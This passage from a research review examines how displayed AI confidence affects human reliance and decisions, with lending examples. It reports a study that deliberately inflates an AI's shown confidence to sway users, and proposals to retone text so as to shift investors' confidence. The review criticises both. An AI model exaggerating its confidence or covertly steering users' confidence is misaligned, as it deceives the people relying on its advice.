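The model alone would have been right 82% of the time, 8 points better than the specialists with the best label. The specialists had no useful information beyond the model's, so they could only improve their decisions by following it more closely. The experiment is good evidence that a well-placed label can reduce the harm people do by overriding a better model, but it doesn't show that the label helps people use their own knowledge. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that people will more often have nothing to add as models gain access to more data, but an officer who has just interviewed the applicant will have something to add. They say they are running further experiments in which people do have private information.

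Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied online participants who checked facts with AI predictions. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, grouping the predictions into categories worked no better in that study than showing the full prediction. The label for each category gave its average score, and the participants were not professionals in the subject. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

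Specialists' preferences are a poor guide to which display works for them. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a two-category label and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had performed best with a label still chose the full score. The benefits also varied by gender. Compared with no AI, the label with its boundary at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Based on such differences, Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to predict that choosing the boundary for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but this gain has not been measured.

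Hoong and Dreyfuss planned a second experiment to test that prediction. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), their registration, sets out a plan to recruit 200 to 300 specialists and compare personal boundaries with common ones. It was last updated in May 2025 and contains no results. Hoong's MIT Sloan page lists a September 2025 version of the original paper. A newer abstract on Dreyfuss's website repeats the main finding about the label but does not mention a second experiment.

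### When a threshold hides what a person needs

A label is most harmful when the decision-maker has relevant information that the score leaves out. Suppose two applicants have default risks of 3% and 15%, both below the lender's break-even point of 16.7%, so the screen shows "below threshold" for each. The loan officer then learns that both work for a factory that is about to close, which triples their odds of default. The first applicant's risk rises to about 8.5%, so that loan is still worth making, but the second's rises to about 35%, well above break-even. An officer who had seen the scores could approve the first loan and refuse the second, but one who had seen only the labels couldn't tell the applicants apart.

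A single threshold also can't suit loans with different break-even points, so an officer who negotiates the interest rate needs the number. The officer also needs it to decide where to spend time, because a file just below the threshold deserves a closer look than one far below it, even though both have the same label.

A threshold would suit the couple even less, because someone else would have chosen what counts as success. A label such as "Likely to beat the mortgage: yes" would be true of the fund but would leave out the chance of a loss.

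A middle category could preserve some of this information for loan officers. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that automated US mortgage systems already sort applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The "Refer" label at least marks cases that need human attention. But the experiment with loan specialists tested only two-category labels, so it can't show whether a third category would keep the four-point gain.

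## How people respond to the confidence they are shown

The loan specialists decided better with a two-category label than with a full score because the label changed how often they followed the model. Most other experiments on displayed confidence use photographs, puzzles or trivia, where researchers know the right answer and can reveal it immediately. They test whether people rely more on advice shown with higher confidence, whether this improves their decisions, and whether they notice when the confidence is wrong. A display can have good results on one of these tests and poor results on the others.

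### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight details, such as age and occupation. The workers earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the participants saw an AI model's confidence, shown as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. Some participants also had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

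Participants trusted the model more in cases where its confidence was higher, even when they couldn't see the prediction, but this alone did not make the final decisions more accurate.

The researchers chose a task on which people and the model did about equally well. In an earlier study they discuss, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

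Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when to trust a model improves people's decisions only if they also know something that makes up for the model's errors. Suppose a calibrated model predicts whether 200 borrowers will repay, with 90% confidence for half of them and 60% for the rest. It gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. A loan officer who finds the same files difficult gets 85 and 55 right working alone. If the officer responds sensibly to the confidence, following the model only when it is 90% sure, they get 145 right, five fewer than if they had followed it every time.

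### Better and worse models

The value of displaying confidence also depends on how good the model is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people each sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "truck". For each photograph, they answered, saw an image classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, one worse than the average person, one about as good and one better. Some saw only the classifier's first choice, while others saw all 16 categories, shaded from white to dark green according to its confidence in each.

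The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 75% of the time without the shading would be right about 77% of the time with it if they had the best classifier, and about 70% if they had the worst. The shading also made people more likely to change their answers when they had the worst classifier and less likely when they had the best.

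The worst classifier had the largest calibration error, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people, but they could not separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so confidence may not explain the whole effect.

Nizri and colleagues studied calibration more directly. In one of their two experiments, 175 online workers played loan officers. For each of 20 loans, participants rated how likely they were to approve it, saw a model's probability of repayment and could revise their rating. They then learned whether the borrower had repaid, and gained or lost up to 10 cents. One group saw the raw probabilities, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.4 percentage points, and another saw recalibrated probabilities with an ECE of 0.6 points.

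Recalibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the model, but the ratings followed it significantly more closely when the researchers also adjusted the recalibrated figures for the way people misperceive probabilities. An experiment in which 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast gave similar results. In both experiments, people reported about the same level of trust whichever of these figures they saw.

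Calibration may still matter. The raw figures were only slightly wrong, so participants had little to react to. Nizri and colleagues measured reliance but did not compare how good the decisions were.

### Matched and mismatched confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice from an "AI" labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

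The researchers called the confidence "calibrated" on eight puzzles, where right answers came with high confidence and wrong answers with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" on seven, where the reverse was true. The other five answers had medium confidence.

| Measure | Matched confidence | Mismatched confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
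| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The automation bias measure covers people who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice. It divides the odds of giving up the right answer by the odds of keeping it. The conservatism bias measure covers people who first answered incorrectly and then saw right advice. It divides the odds of rejecting that advice by the odds of accepting it. For both measures, a value above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer rejected the advice.

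However, a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. By this experiment's definition, even a perfectly calibrated model would count as miscalibrated on every borrower who defaulted after a low risk score. The experiment varied something closer to resolution than to calibration.

This definition also makes part of the gain mechanical. For example, a person might solve 26% of puzzles alone, follow high-confidence advice half the time and always ignore low-confidence advice. Assume that half the advice is right, whether confidence is matched or mismatched. With matched confidence, when the advice is right, the person corrects half of the 74% of first answers that were wrong. When it is wrong, they lose nothing, so the average gain is 18.5 points. With mismatched confidence, the person ignores all the right advice and gives up half of their correct answers when the advice is wrong,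 for an average loss of 6.5 points. The difference is 25 points, even though this person judges the advice only by its confidence label.

The actual difference was 18 points, so the experiment is good evidence that people follow confident advice, but weaker evidence of the benefits of calibration. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each, so the puzzles with matched confidence may have been ones on which advice was more useful.

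### Noticing that the confidence is wrong

A better test of calibration varies the AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI named the right city 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

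The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They did ten practice tasks without learning the answers, said whether the AI's confidence seemed too low, about right or too high, and then did 30 more tasks. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, while most thought the confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, another 126 people were told at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also saw the right answers during practice and the AI's overall accuracy afterwards. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

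| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's average confidence was off by ten points, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of its advice, and recognising the error did not restore it. People who learned that their AI was overconfident adopted its advice much less often, even less often than people with the well-calibrated AI. They made fewer mistakes by following bad advice but more by rejecting good advice. It would have been sensible to subtract about ten points from each confidence figure, but many participants also lost trust in the answers, which were as accurate as before.

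Li and colleagues conclude that developers should correct the AI's miscalibrated confidence. They still favour telling people about any miscalibration that remains, even though this did not improve decisions in their experiment. Participants received both a warning and feedback, so it is unclear from the results which of the two caused the distrust.

Fregosi and colleagues are more optimistic that people can sense a mismatch. Their participants rated advice with matched confidence as slightly more useful than advice with mismatched confidence, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale. This is weak evidence, because the confidence label affected ratings far more than the match did. The same participants gave high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87.

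### Learning from repeated outcomes

Ten practice tasks may be too few for anyone to learn how to interpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials with immediate feedback. On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

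The AI was right half the time in every group. In one group, its confidence was usually above 50% when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The overconfident version raised all the confidence figures, and the underconfident version lowered them. The last version reversed the link between confidence and accuracy, so high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
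|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with consistently wrong confidence as with standard confidence. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of participants in that group failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the accuracy a person expects from the AI, then

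ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the confidence they are shown. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every confidence figure at face value. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust b by a fraction of the difference, and w by a fraction of the difference multiplied by ln(c/(1 − c)).

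Participants began with too much trust, treating a displayed 50% as about 65%. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. Under this model, they treated a displayed 60% as about 70% at the start and about 32% at the end.

These were favourable conditions for learning. Someone who understood the confidence perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. Participants saw the outcome after every trial, and the whole experiment took about nine minutes. Unlike those who had first named a city, they had no judgement of their own to defend.

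### Slow recovery after confident errors

An AI can also be reliable for a while, fail several times and then become reliable again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Players saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, which were invented so that players could not look up the truth. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was higher when it was right. For some players, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly but with high confidence.

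Five confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5. Players who saw them went on to earn 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 for players who saw none. Players who saw five correct answers given with low confidence earned 4.2 cents. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets.

People's judgement recovered before their willingness to bet. After question 40, players who had seen the five errors were right about the AI 90% of the time, compared with 92% for players who had seen none, but they bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. The distrust also spread between subjects. Errors in only mathematics or only trivia lowered bets on both, though more in the affected subject.

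Some of this caution was reasonable. Players could not know that the confident errors were over, and smaller bets protected them if the errors came back. People may have adapted better in *Learning to Trust* because the AI's confidence was wrong in the same way throughout, so they could correct for it. After five sudden errors, people have reason to expect that the system may fail again without warning.

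### Confidence in words

A language model's answer gives readers an impression of confidence even without a percentage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and calls the difference the calibration gap. If the model's internal confidence in its savings advice is 60% and a couple reading it are 85% sure it is right, the gap is 25 points. The paper also compares resolution, which is how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

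UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, reports that people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. It also reports that models can learn to write explanations that help readers judge uncertainty better. A language model may therefore have useful information about its own reliability that readers never see.

The opening words of an answer can make an enormous difference to whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often they did so for different phrases:

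| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Nearly everyone discarded answers that opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", even though a model may use that phrase when its answer has a 60% chance of being right. People who do this avoid wrong answers but also miss some right ones. They relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular level of confidence, as much as on "I'm fairly sure it's". A household may therefore take unhedged advice as a sign that the assistant is fairly confident.

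Small differences between phrases are less reliable. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgements, so "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" might change places in another sample. The difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance, and it shows why a model's choice of words needs to match its accuracy. If a developer trains an assistant to sound modest about everything, people may ignore its good advice along with its bad.

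### Deliberate exaggeration

If people give good advice too little weight, a developer could compensate by making the advice look more certain than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

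The advice was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, but people used it only partly. They changed their response in about half of all cases. On the census task, their accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.6%, but copying the advice would have raised it much further.

The researchers used these responses to build a model of human behaviour. One part predicted whether a person would react to the advice at all, and another predicted how far they would move. They then searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that would lead to the most accurate final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, the distorted confidence is

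1/(1 + e^−(αA + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence shown stays the same. Raising β to 1 turns 60% into about 80% and 90% into about 96%. The recommended answer never changes. In new trials with hundreds of people, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that advice distorted this way improved final decisions on all four tasks.

The distortion works for much the same reason as calibrated coarsening, by making people give more weight to a source that judges better than they do. But it shows people a false figure, such as 80% for what is really 60%, whereas a coarse label such as "above 50" is still true. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that designers need to consider how people interpret confidence.

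The adjustment that Nizri and colleagues propose is easier to defend, because it is meant to give people a more accurate impression. But people differ, so a figure that corrects one officer's mistake will mislead another who reads probabilities correctly or checks them against a break-even point.

The one-year £10,000 loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above about 83%. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance. With β = 1, the screen shows 89%, and an officer who trusts that figure approves a loan with an expected loss of £600. Exaggeration would also lead officers to give too little weight to private information, such as news that the applicant's employer is closing.

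The benefit also seems unlikely to last once people can discover the exaggeration. Participants in the exaggeration experiments learned the advice's overall accuracy but never found out which individual answers were right. *Learning to Trust* suggests that people who do find out will start to discount inflated figures. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors can reduce trust for a long time, and they note that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study effects over time.

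Li and colleagues also warn that whoever adjusts the confidence may have an interest in the decision. A bank that earns a fee when a customer buys a fund could raise the confidence it displays and say it was correcting for excessive caution. The customer would have no way to tell whether the change was for their benefit or the bank's.

### What should carry over to finance

People will probably also rely on confident advice in lending and household finance. They did so in tasks involving photographs, puzzles and trivia, with or without feedback. The effect may be weaker among experienced loan officers, but the loan specialists also responded strongly to a simple label. A bank should expect any confidence it displays to change decisions, even when the figure is wrong.

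People will probably find it even harder to notice when a system's stated confidence is wrong in finance. Suppose a system claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Someone who kept perfect records would need about 80 known outcomes to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. A loan officer could take years to see that many, and the couple with £20,000 will see only one. The successful learning in *Learning to Trust* is therefore the result least likely to carry over to individuals.

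Loan officers see outcomes only for approved borrowers, so they can eventually learn that a model understates risk but have little chance of learning that it overstates risk. Participants in the experiments with feedback saw both kinds of error.

Loan officers could develop the lasting distrust seen in the betting game even if their model is perfectly calibrated. Some borrowers with a 5% risk will still default, and an officer may remember those defaults as confident errors and start to ignore good scores. In a recession the defaults come close together, as the five errors did in the game. But some distrust would then be justified, because a model built on data from better years may be understating the risk.

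The sizes of the gains should not carry over to the one-year loan, because the experiments mostly treated all mistakes as equally bad. On that loan, a default costs the bank £6,000, while turning down a good borrower costs it £1,200. If a display led an officer to approve four more good borrowers and one more who defaulted, the officer would be more accurate but the bank would lose £1,200.

A bank can do much of the learning that an individual officer cannot. It can recalibrate the model's confidence figures before anyone sees them. Li and colleagues' results suggest this is better than warning officers that the model is overconfident. For household advice, a developer can at least test how people interpret the assistant's wording.

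## Combining a person's judgement with the machine's

Recalibration can make a model's score more accurate, but the loan officer still has to decide when to depart from it. Sometimes the officer has private information, such as what the applicant said in an interview. An officer who sees only the model's data can still help if their mistakes differ from the model's. For example, they may notice that a £3,000 payment the model counted as salary was a loan from a relative. Neither advantage helps much unless the officer can often tell which judgement is right when they and the model disagree. If they can, the officer and the model together may decide better than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

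### Adding a fact to a score

Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting. In the interview, a loan officer learns that the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job. The model has no data on such contracts, which are half as common among people who default as among people who repay.

The officer can combine the two by using odds, which are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Halving them gives 1 to 8, which is a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

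ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(P(fact | default)/P(fact | repayment)).

Here p is the model's probability and p′ is the updated probability. The one-year £10,000 loan breaks even at a default risk of 1/6, so the contract turns an expected loss of £240 into an expected profit of £400.

The rule works only if contracts are also half as common among defaulters as among repayers when we compare applicants with the same score. If the model already uses something closely related, such as recent pay rises, the officer would count part of the good news twice. Suppose that among applicants with the same score, contracts are 80% as common among defaulters as among repayers. The risk then falls only to 16.7%, and the loan just breaks even.

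The absence of good news also affects the risk estimate. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers have such a contract, an applicant scored at a 20% risk of default has a 25% risk once the officer learns there is no contract. An officer who lowers the risk for applicants with a contract but never raises it for those without one will approve too many loans.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose an officer and a model separately decide whether to approve or refuse each of 1,000 cases, and the bank can later find out which decision was right.

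| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 580 | 120 |
| Officer wrong | 220 | 80 |

Of 1,000 cases, the model alone gets 800 right and the officer alone gets 700. They disagree on 340. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 920 right and miss the 80 where both made the same mistake.

Officer A follows the model in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. A therefore makes 580 + 198 + 36 = 814 correct decisions, 14 more than the model alone. Officer B follows the model in 80% of both kinds of disagreement and makes 580 + 176 + 24 = 780 correct decisions. Both do much better than an officer working alone, but only A achieves complementarity.

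| Measure | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: followed the model when only the officer was right | 84 of 120 (70%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Under-reliance: rejected the model when only the model was right | 22 of 220 (10%) | 44 of 220 (20%) |
| Right overrides | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong overrides | 22 | 44 |
| Value of overrides: right minus wrong | +14 | −20 |
| Final decisions that match the model's | 94% | 93% |

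Officer A overrides the model three times as often when it is wrong as when it is right, while officer B overrides it equally often in both cases. A manager who looked only at the last row would miss this difference. When an officer and the model disagree, the model is right more often, so an officer has to override it at least 1.8 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right to match its accuracy.

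Published reliance rates can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) define over-reliance as the share of all wrong advice that ends in a wrong decision. This includes the 80 cases in which the officer made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so A's over-reliance rises from 70% to 82%. For under-reliance, they divide by all right advice, which lowers A's rate from 10% to about 3%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that how well people decide alone affects their measures.

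Counting decisions also leaves out the cost of each mistake, and a default on the one-year loan loses the bank five times what a repaid loan earns. When an officer approves applicants the model would refuse, more than five in six of them must repay for the overrides to make money. When the officer refuses applicants the model would approve, the overrides save the bank money if more than one in six would have defaulted. The bank should therefore assess the two kinds of override separately.

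### The best use of the available information

It would be unfair to expect 920 correct decisions from an officer who has no way to know which side is right. A decision-theoretic benchmark instead compares people with the best they could have done using the information they had. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, define the best decision for a person with confidence h who sees a model's confidence b as the action a that maximises

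E[u(a, Y) | H = h, B = b],

where Y is the outcome and u is the value of taking that action when that outcome occurs. The value lost by choosing differently is called regret.

Suppose 100 applicants are each scored at a 20% risk. If the bank uses only the score, it should refuse them all and earn nothing. If officers also ask about job contracts, they will find that 36 applicants have one and 64 don't. The risk is 11% for the first group and 25% for the second. The bank should then approve only the 36, for an expected profit of £14,400.

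An officer who approves 30 of the 36 good risks and six bad ones has an expected profit of £8,400, or 58% of what was available. Of the missing £6,000, £2,400 comes from refusing six good risks and £3,600 from approving six bad ones. Because this measure uses expected profit, nobody has to wait to see which loans default, and the officer isn't blamed for a sensible loan that goes wrong.

The benchmark can also show that there was nothing to gain from adding the officers' judgement to the model's. If officers have no information beyond the model's data and interpret that data no better than the model does, they can at best match the model, however well the bank trains them. This seems to have been true of the loan specialists who saw coarse labels, whose own judgement added nothing to the model's prediction.

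### What a bank has to record

Each measure needs different records.

| What the bank wants to know | What it has to record |
|---|---|
| Value of overrides | The recommendation, the final decision and whether the borrower repaid |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | All of the above, plus the officer's own decision before seeing the score |
| Whether a private fact is informative | Whether the fact was present or absent in every case where the officer checked, not only in overrides |
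| Profit compared with the best available | The score as displayed, the model version, the officer's own estimate and the gain or loss expected on that loan |

Recording a first decision takes time and changes how officers work, so a bank might do it only for a random sample of applications. It could then test whether officers have private information by using that sample to fit a model that predicts default from both the score and the officer's first estimate. If the officer's estimate doesn't improve predictions on new cases, the bank has no evidence that it adds anything to the score.

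The harder problem is that the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out whether officers were right to refuse people the model would have approved, the bank would have to lend to some of those people at random, as Monedo did with applicants in Spain.

Even when every outcome is known, judging one officer takes many cases. Officer A made 58 overrides in 1,000 decisions, with an estimated value of +14 and a 95% range, from chance alone, of about −1 to +29. A bank that rewarded or retrained officers based on a few dozen overrides would mostly be responding to luck.

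### How often complementarity occurs

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers registered their plan in advance and collected 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, so it can be used to compare experiments that measure performance in different ways.

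| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

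On average across experiments, people performed better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change this result. It depended most on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any particular bank.

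Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. When identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

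That may be true, but arithmetic could explain part of the pattern. If an officer follows the model in half of the disagreements where the model is right and a fifth of those where it is wrong, the officer gets 786 of the 1,000 cases above right, 14 fewer than the model. If the two accuracies were swapped, so that only the officer was right in 220 cases and only the model in 120, the same habits would give the officer 816 right, 16 more than the officer would get alone. The officer is equally good at telling who is right in both examples, but favouring one's own view causes fewer errors when that view is more often right.

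In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive but very uncertain (+0.22, with a range of −0.42 to 0.87). Little evidence shows whether banks would do better by dividing the work, for example by having officers verify documents and the model estimate the risk.

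### Whether feedback changes the result

Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026). They argue that the result looks pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people judged 30 cases in one session, without practising first or being shown the right answers afterwards. Only ten of the 74 papers included a condition in which people saw the outcomes.

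People and AI working together averaged +0.12 with outcome feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the two alone. The evidence for a difference was tentative, but it was stronger in experiments that also explained the AI's advice, where the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened.

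None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. The best result, for feedback with explanations, rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Lenders get feedback that is both delayed and noisy, and Berger and colleagues warn that either makes learning harder.

They also cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) that many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the right answer. Some failures of complementarity may therefore reflect the design of the experiment more than people's judgement. But Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well known to produce complementarity. A bank that records officers' own estimates could test this without asking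 anyone to decide whether to trust the officer or the AI.

### People's confidence in themselves

Whether an officer overrides a model depends partly on how sure the officer is of their own view. Ma and colleagues ran three studies of this, using the task of predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first study, 94 people made a prediction, stated their confidence, saw the advice of a model that was right 75% of the time, and decided again. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less well tended to show more over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and more under-reliance (0.40). This doesn't show that misjudging their own accuracy caused the reliance mistakes, since people who were bad at the task may have been prone to both.

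The second study tested three ways to help people judge their own accuracy, with 241 people working without AI. One group had to explain what might make their prediction wrong. A second could bet on each prediction, and a third began with a training session that showed them the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than a group with no help, but only the groups that gave explanations or had training were better calibrated. People found explaining how they might be wrong more mentally demanding. The group with no help was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs.

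In the third study, 117 people worked with the AI, about half of them after the training session. The trained group under-relied on the AI less but over-relied on it no less, and its final accuracy was higher than both the untrained group's and the AI's 75%. Trained people also more often chose whichever answer was held with more confidence, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide and led to more mistakes when it wasn't.

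But the training also made people better at the task. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, and its final accuracy was not significantly higher. It also did not do significantly better when the person and the AI first disagreed, which is the best test of whether people had learned when to trust the AI over themselves. A bank could still use such training to improve officers' judgement, but the study is weak evidence that the training helps them combine that judgement with a model's.

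### The investment experiment

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to investing. In the study, 121 people in the UK read short summaries of earnings calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a scale that also recorded their confidence, saw an AI prediction labelled as either 51% or 80% accurate, and then answered again. Each person did this for 20 companies, which gave 2,420 decisions.

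Participants switched to the AI's answer in 42% of disagreements when their own confidence was low, and in 23% when it was high. Confident participants accepted 30% of the advice labelled 80% accurate, while unconfident participants accepted 40% of the advice labelled 51% accurate.

| When person and AI disagreed | Accepted, low self-confidence | Accepted, high self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
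| AI wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Takayanagi and colleagues report that shaping people's confidence could improve performance by 47.6% or 51.6%. They measured the acceptance rates in the table but simulated these gains, and nobody in the experiment received such an intervention. The 47.6% is the relative increase in acceptance, from 27.9% to 41.2%, if confident people became unconfident whenever the AI was right. The 51.6% is the relative fall in acceptance, from 43.2% to 20.9%, if unconfident people became confident whenever it was wrong. Neither is a gain in accuracy. A system that could detect when the AI was wrong could correct the advice instead.

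The same figures suggest that lowering everyone's confidence would be a mistake. If confident people started to behave like unconfident ones, they would accept correct advice 13 percentage points more often, but wrong advice 22 points more often.

The researchers also tested whether such interventions might be feasible. Simple models correctly predicted whether a person's confidence was high or low 67% of the time. Participants were more confident after reading summaries with a positive or negative tone than after neutral ones, so the researchers propose rewriting text to adjust investors' confidence. They did not test whether this improves decisions. A firm that changed the tone of company news to adjust clients' confidence would also be influencing them in a way they could hardly detect.

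### Why a calibrated score can be hard to combine

Even an officer with good self-knowledge may struggle to use a well-calibrated score, because the score is right on average over everyone who receives it but can be wrong for the applicants who worry that officer (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*).

Suppose a calibrated model gives 500 applicants a 6% risk and another 500 a 12% risk. An officer interviews each applicant and feels either comfortable or worried about them.

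| Score | Officer's view | Applicants | Defaults | Actual risk | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Comfortable | 450 | 18 | 4% | Approve |
| 6% | Worried | 50 | 12 | 24% | Refuse |
| 12% | Comfortable | 300 | 36 | 12% | Approve |
| 12% | Worried | 200 | 24 | 12% | Approve |

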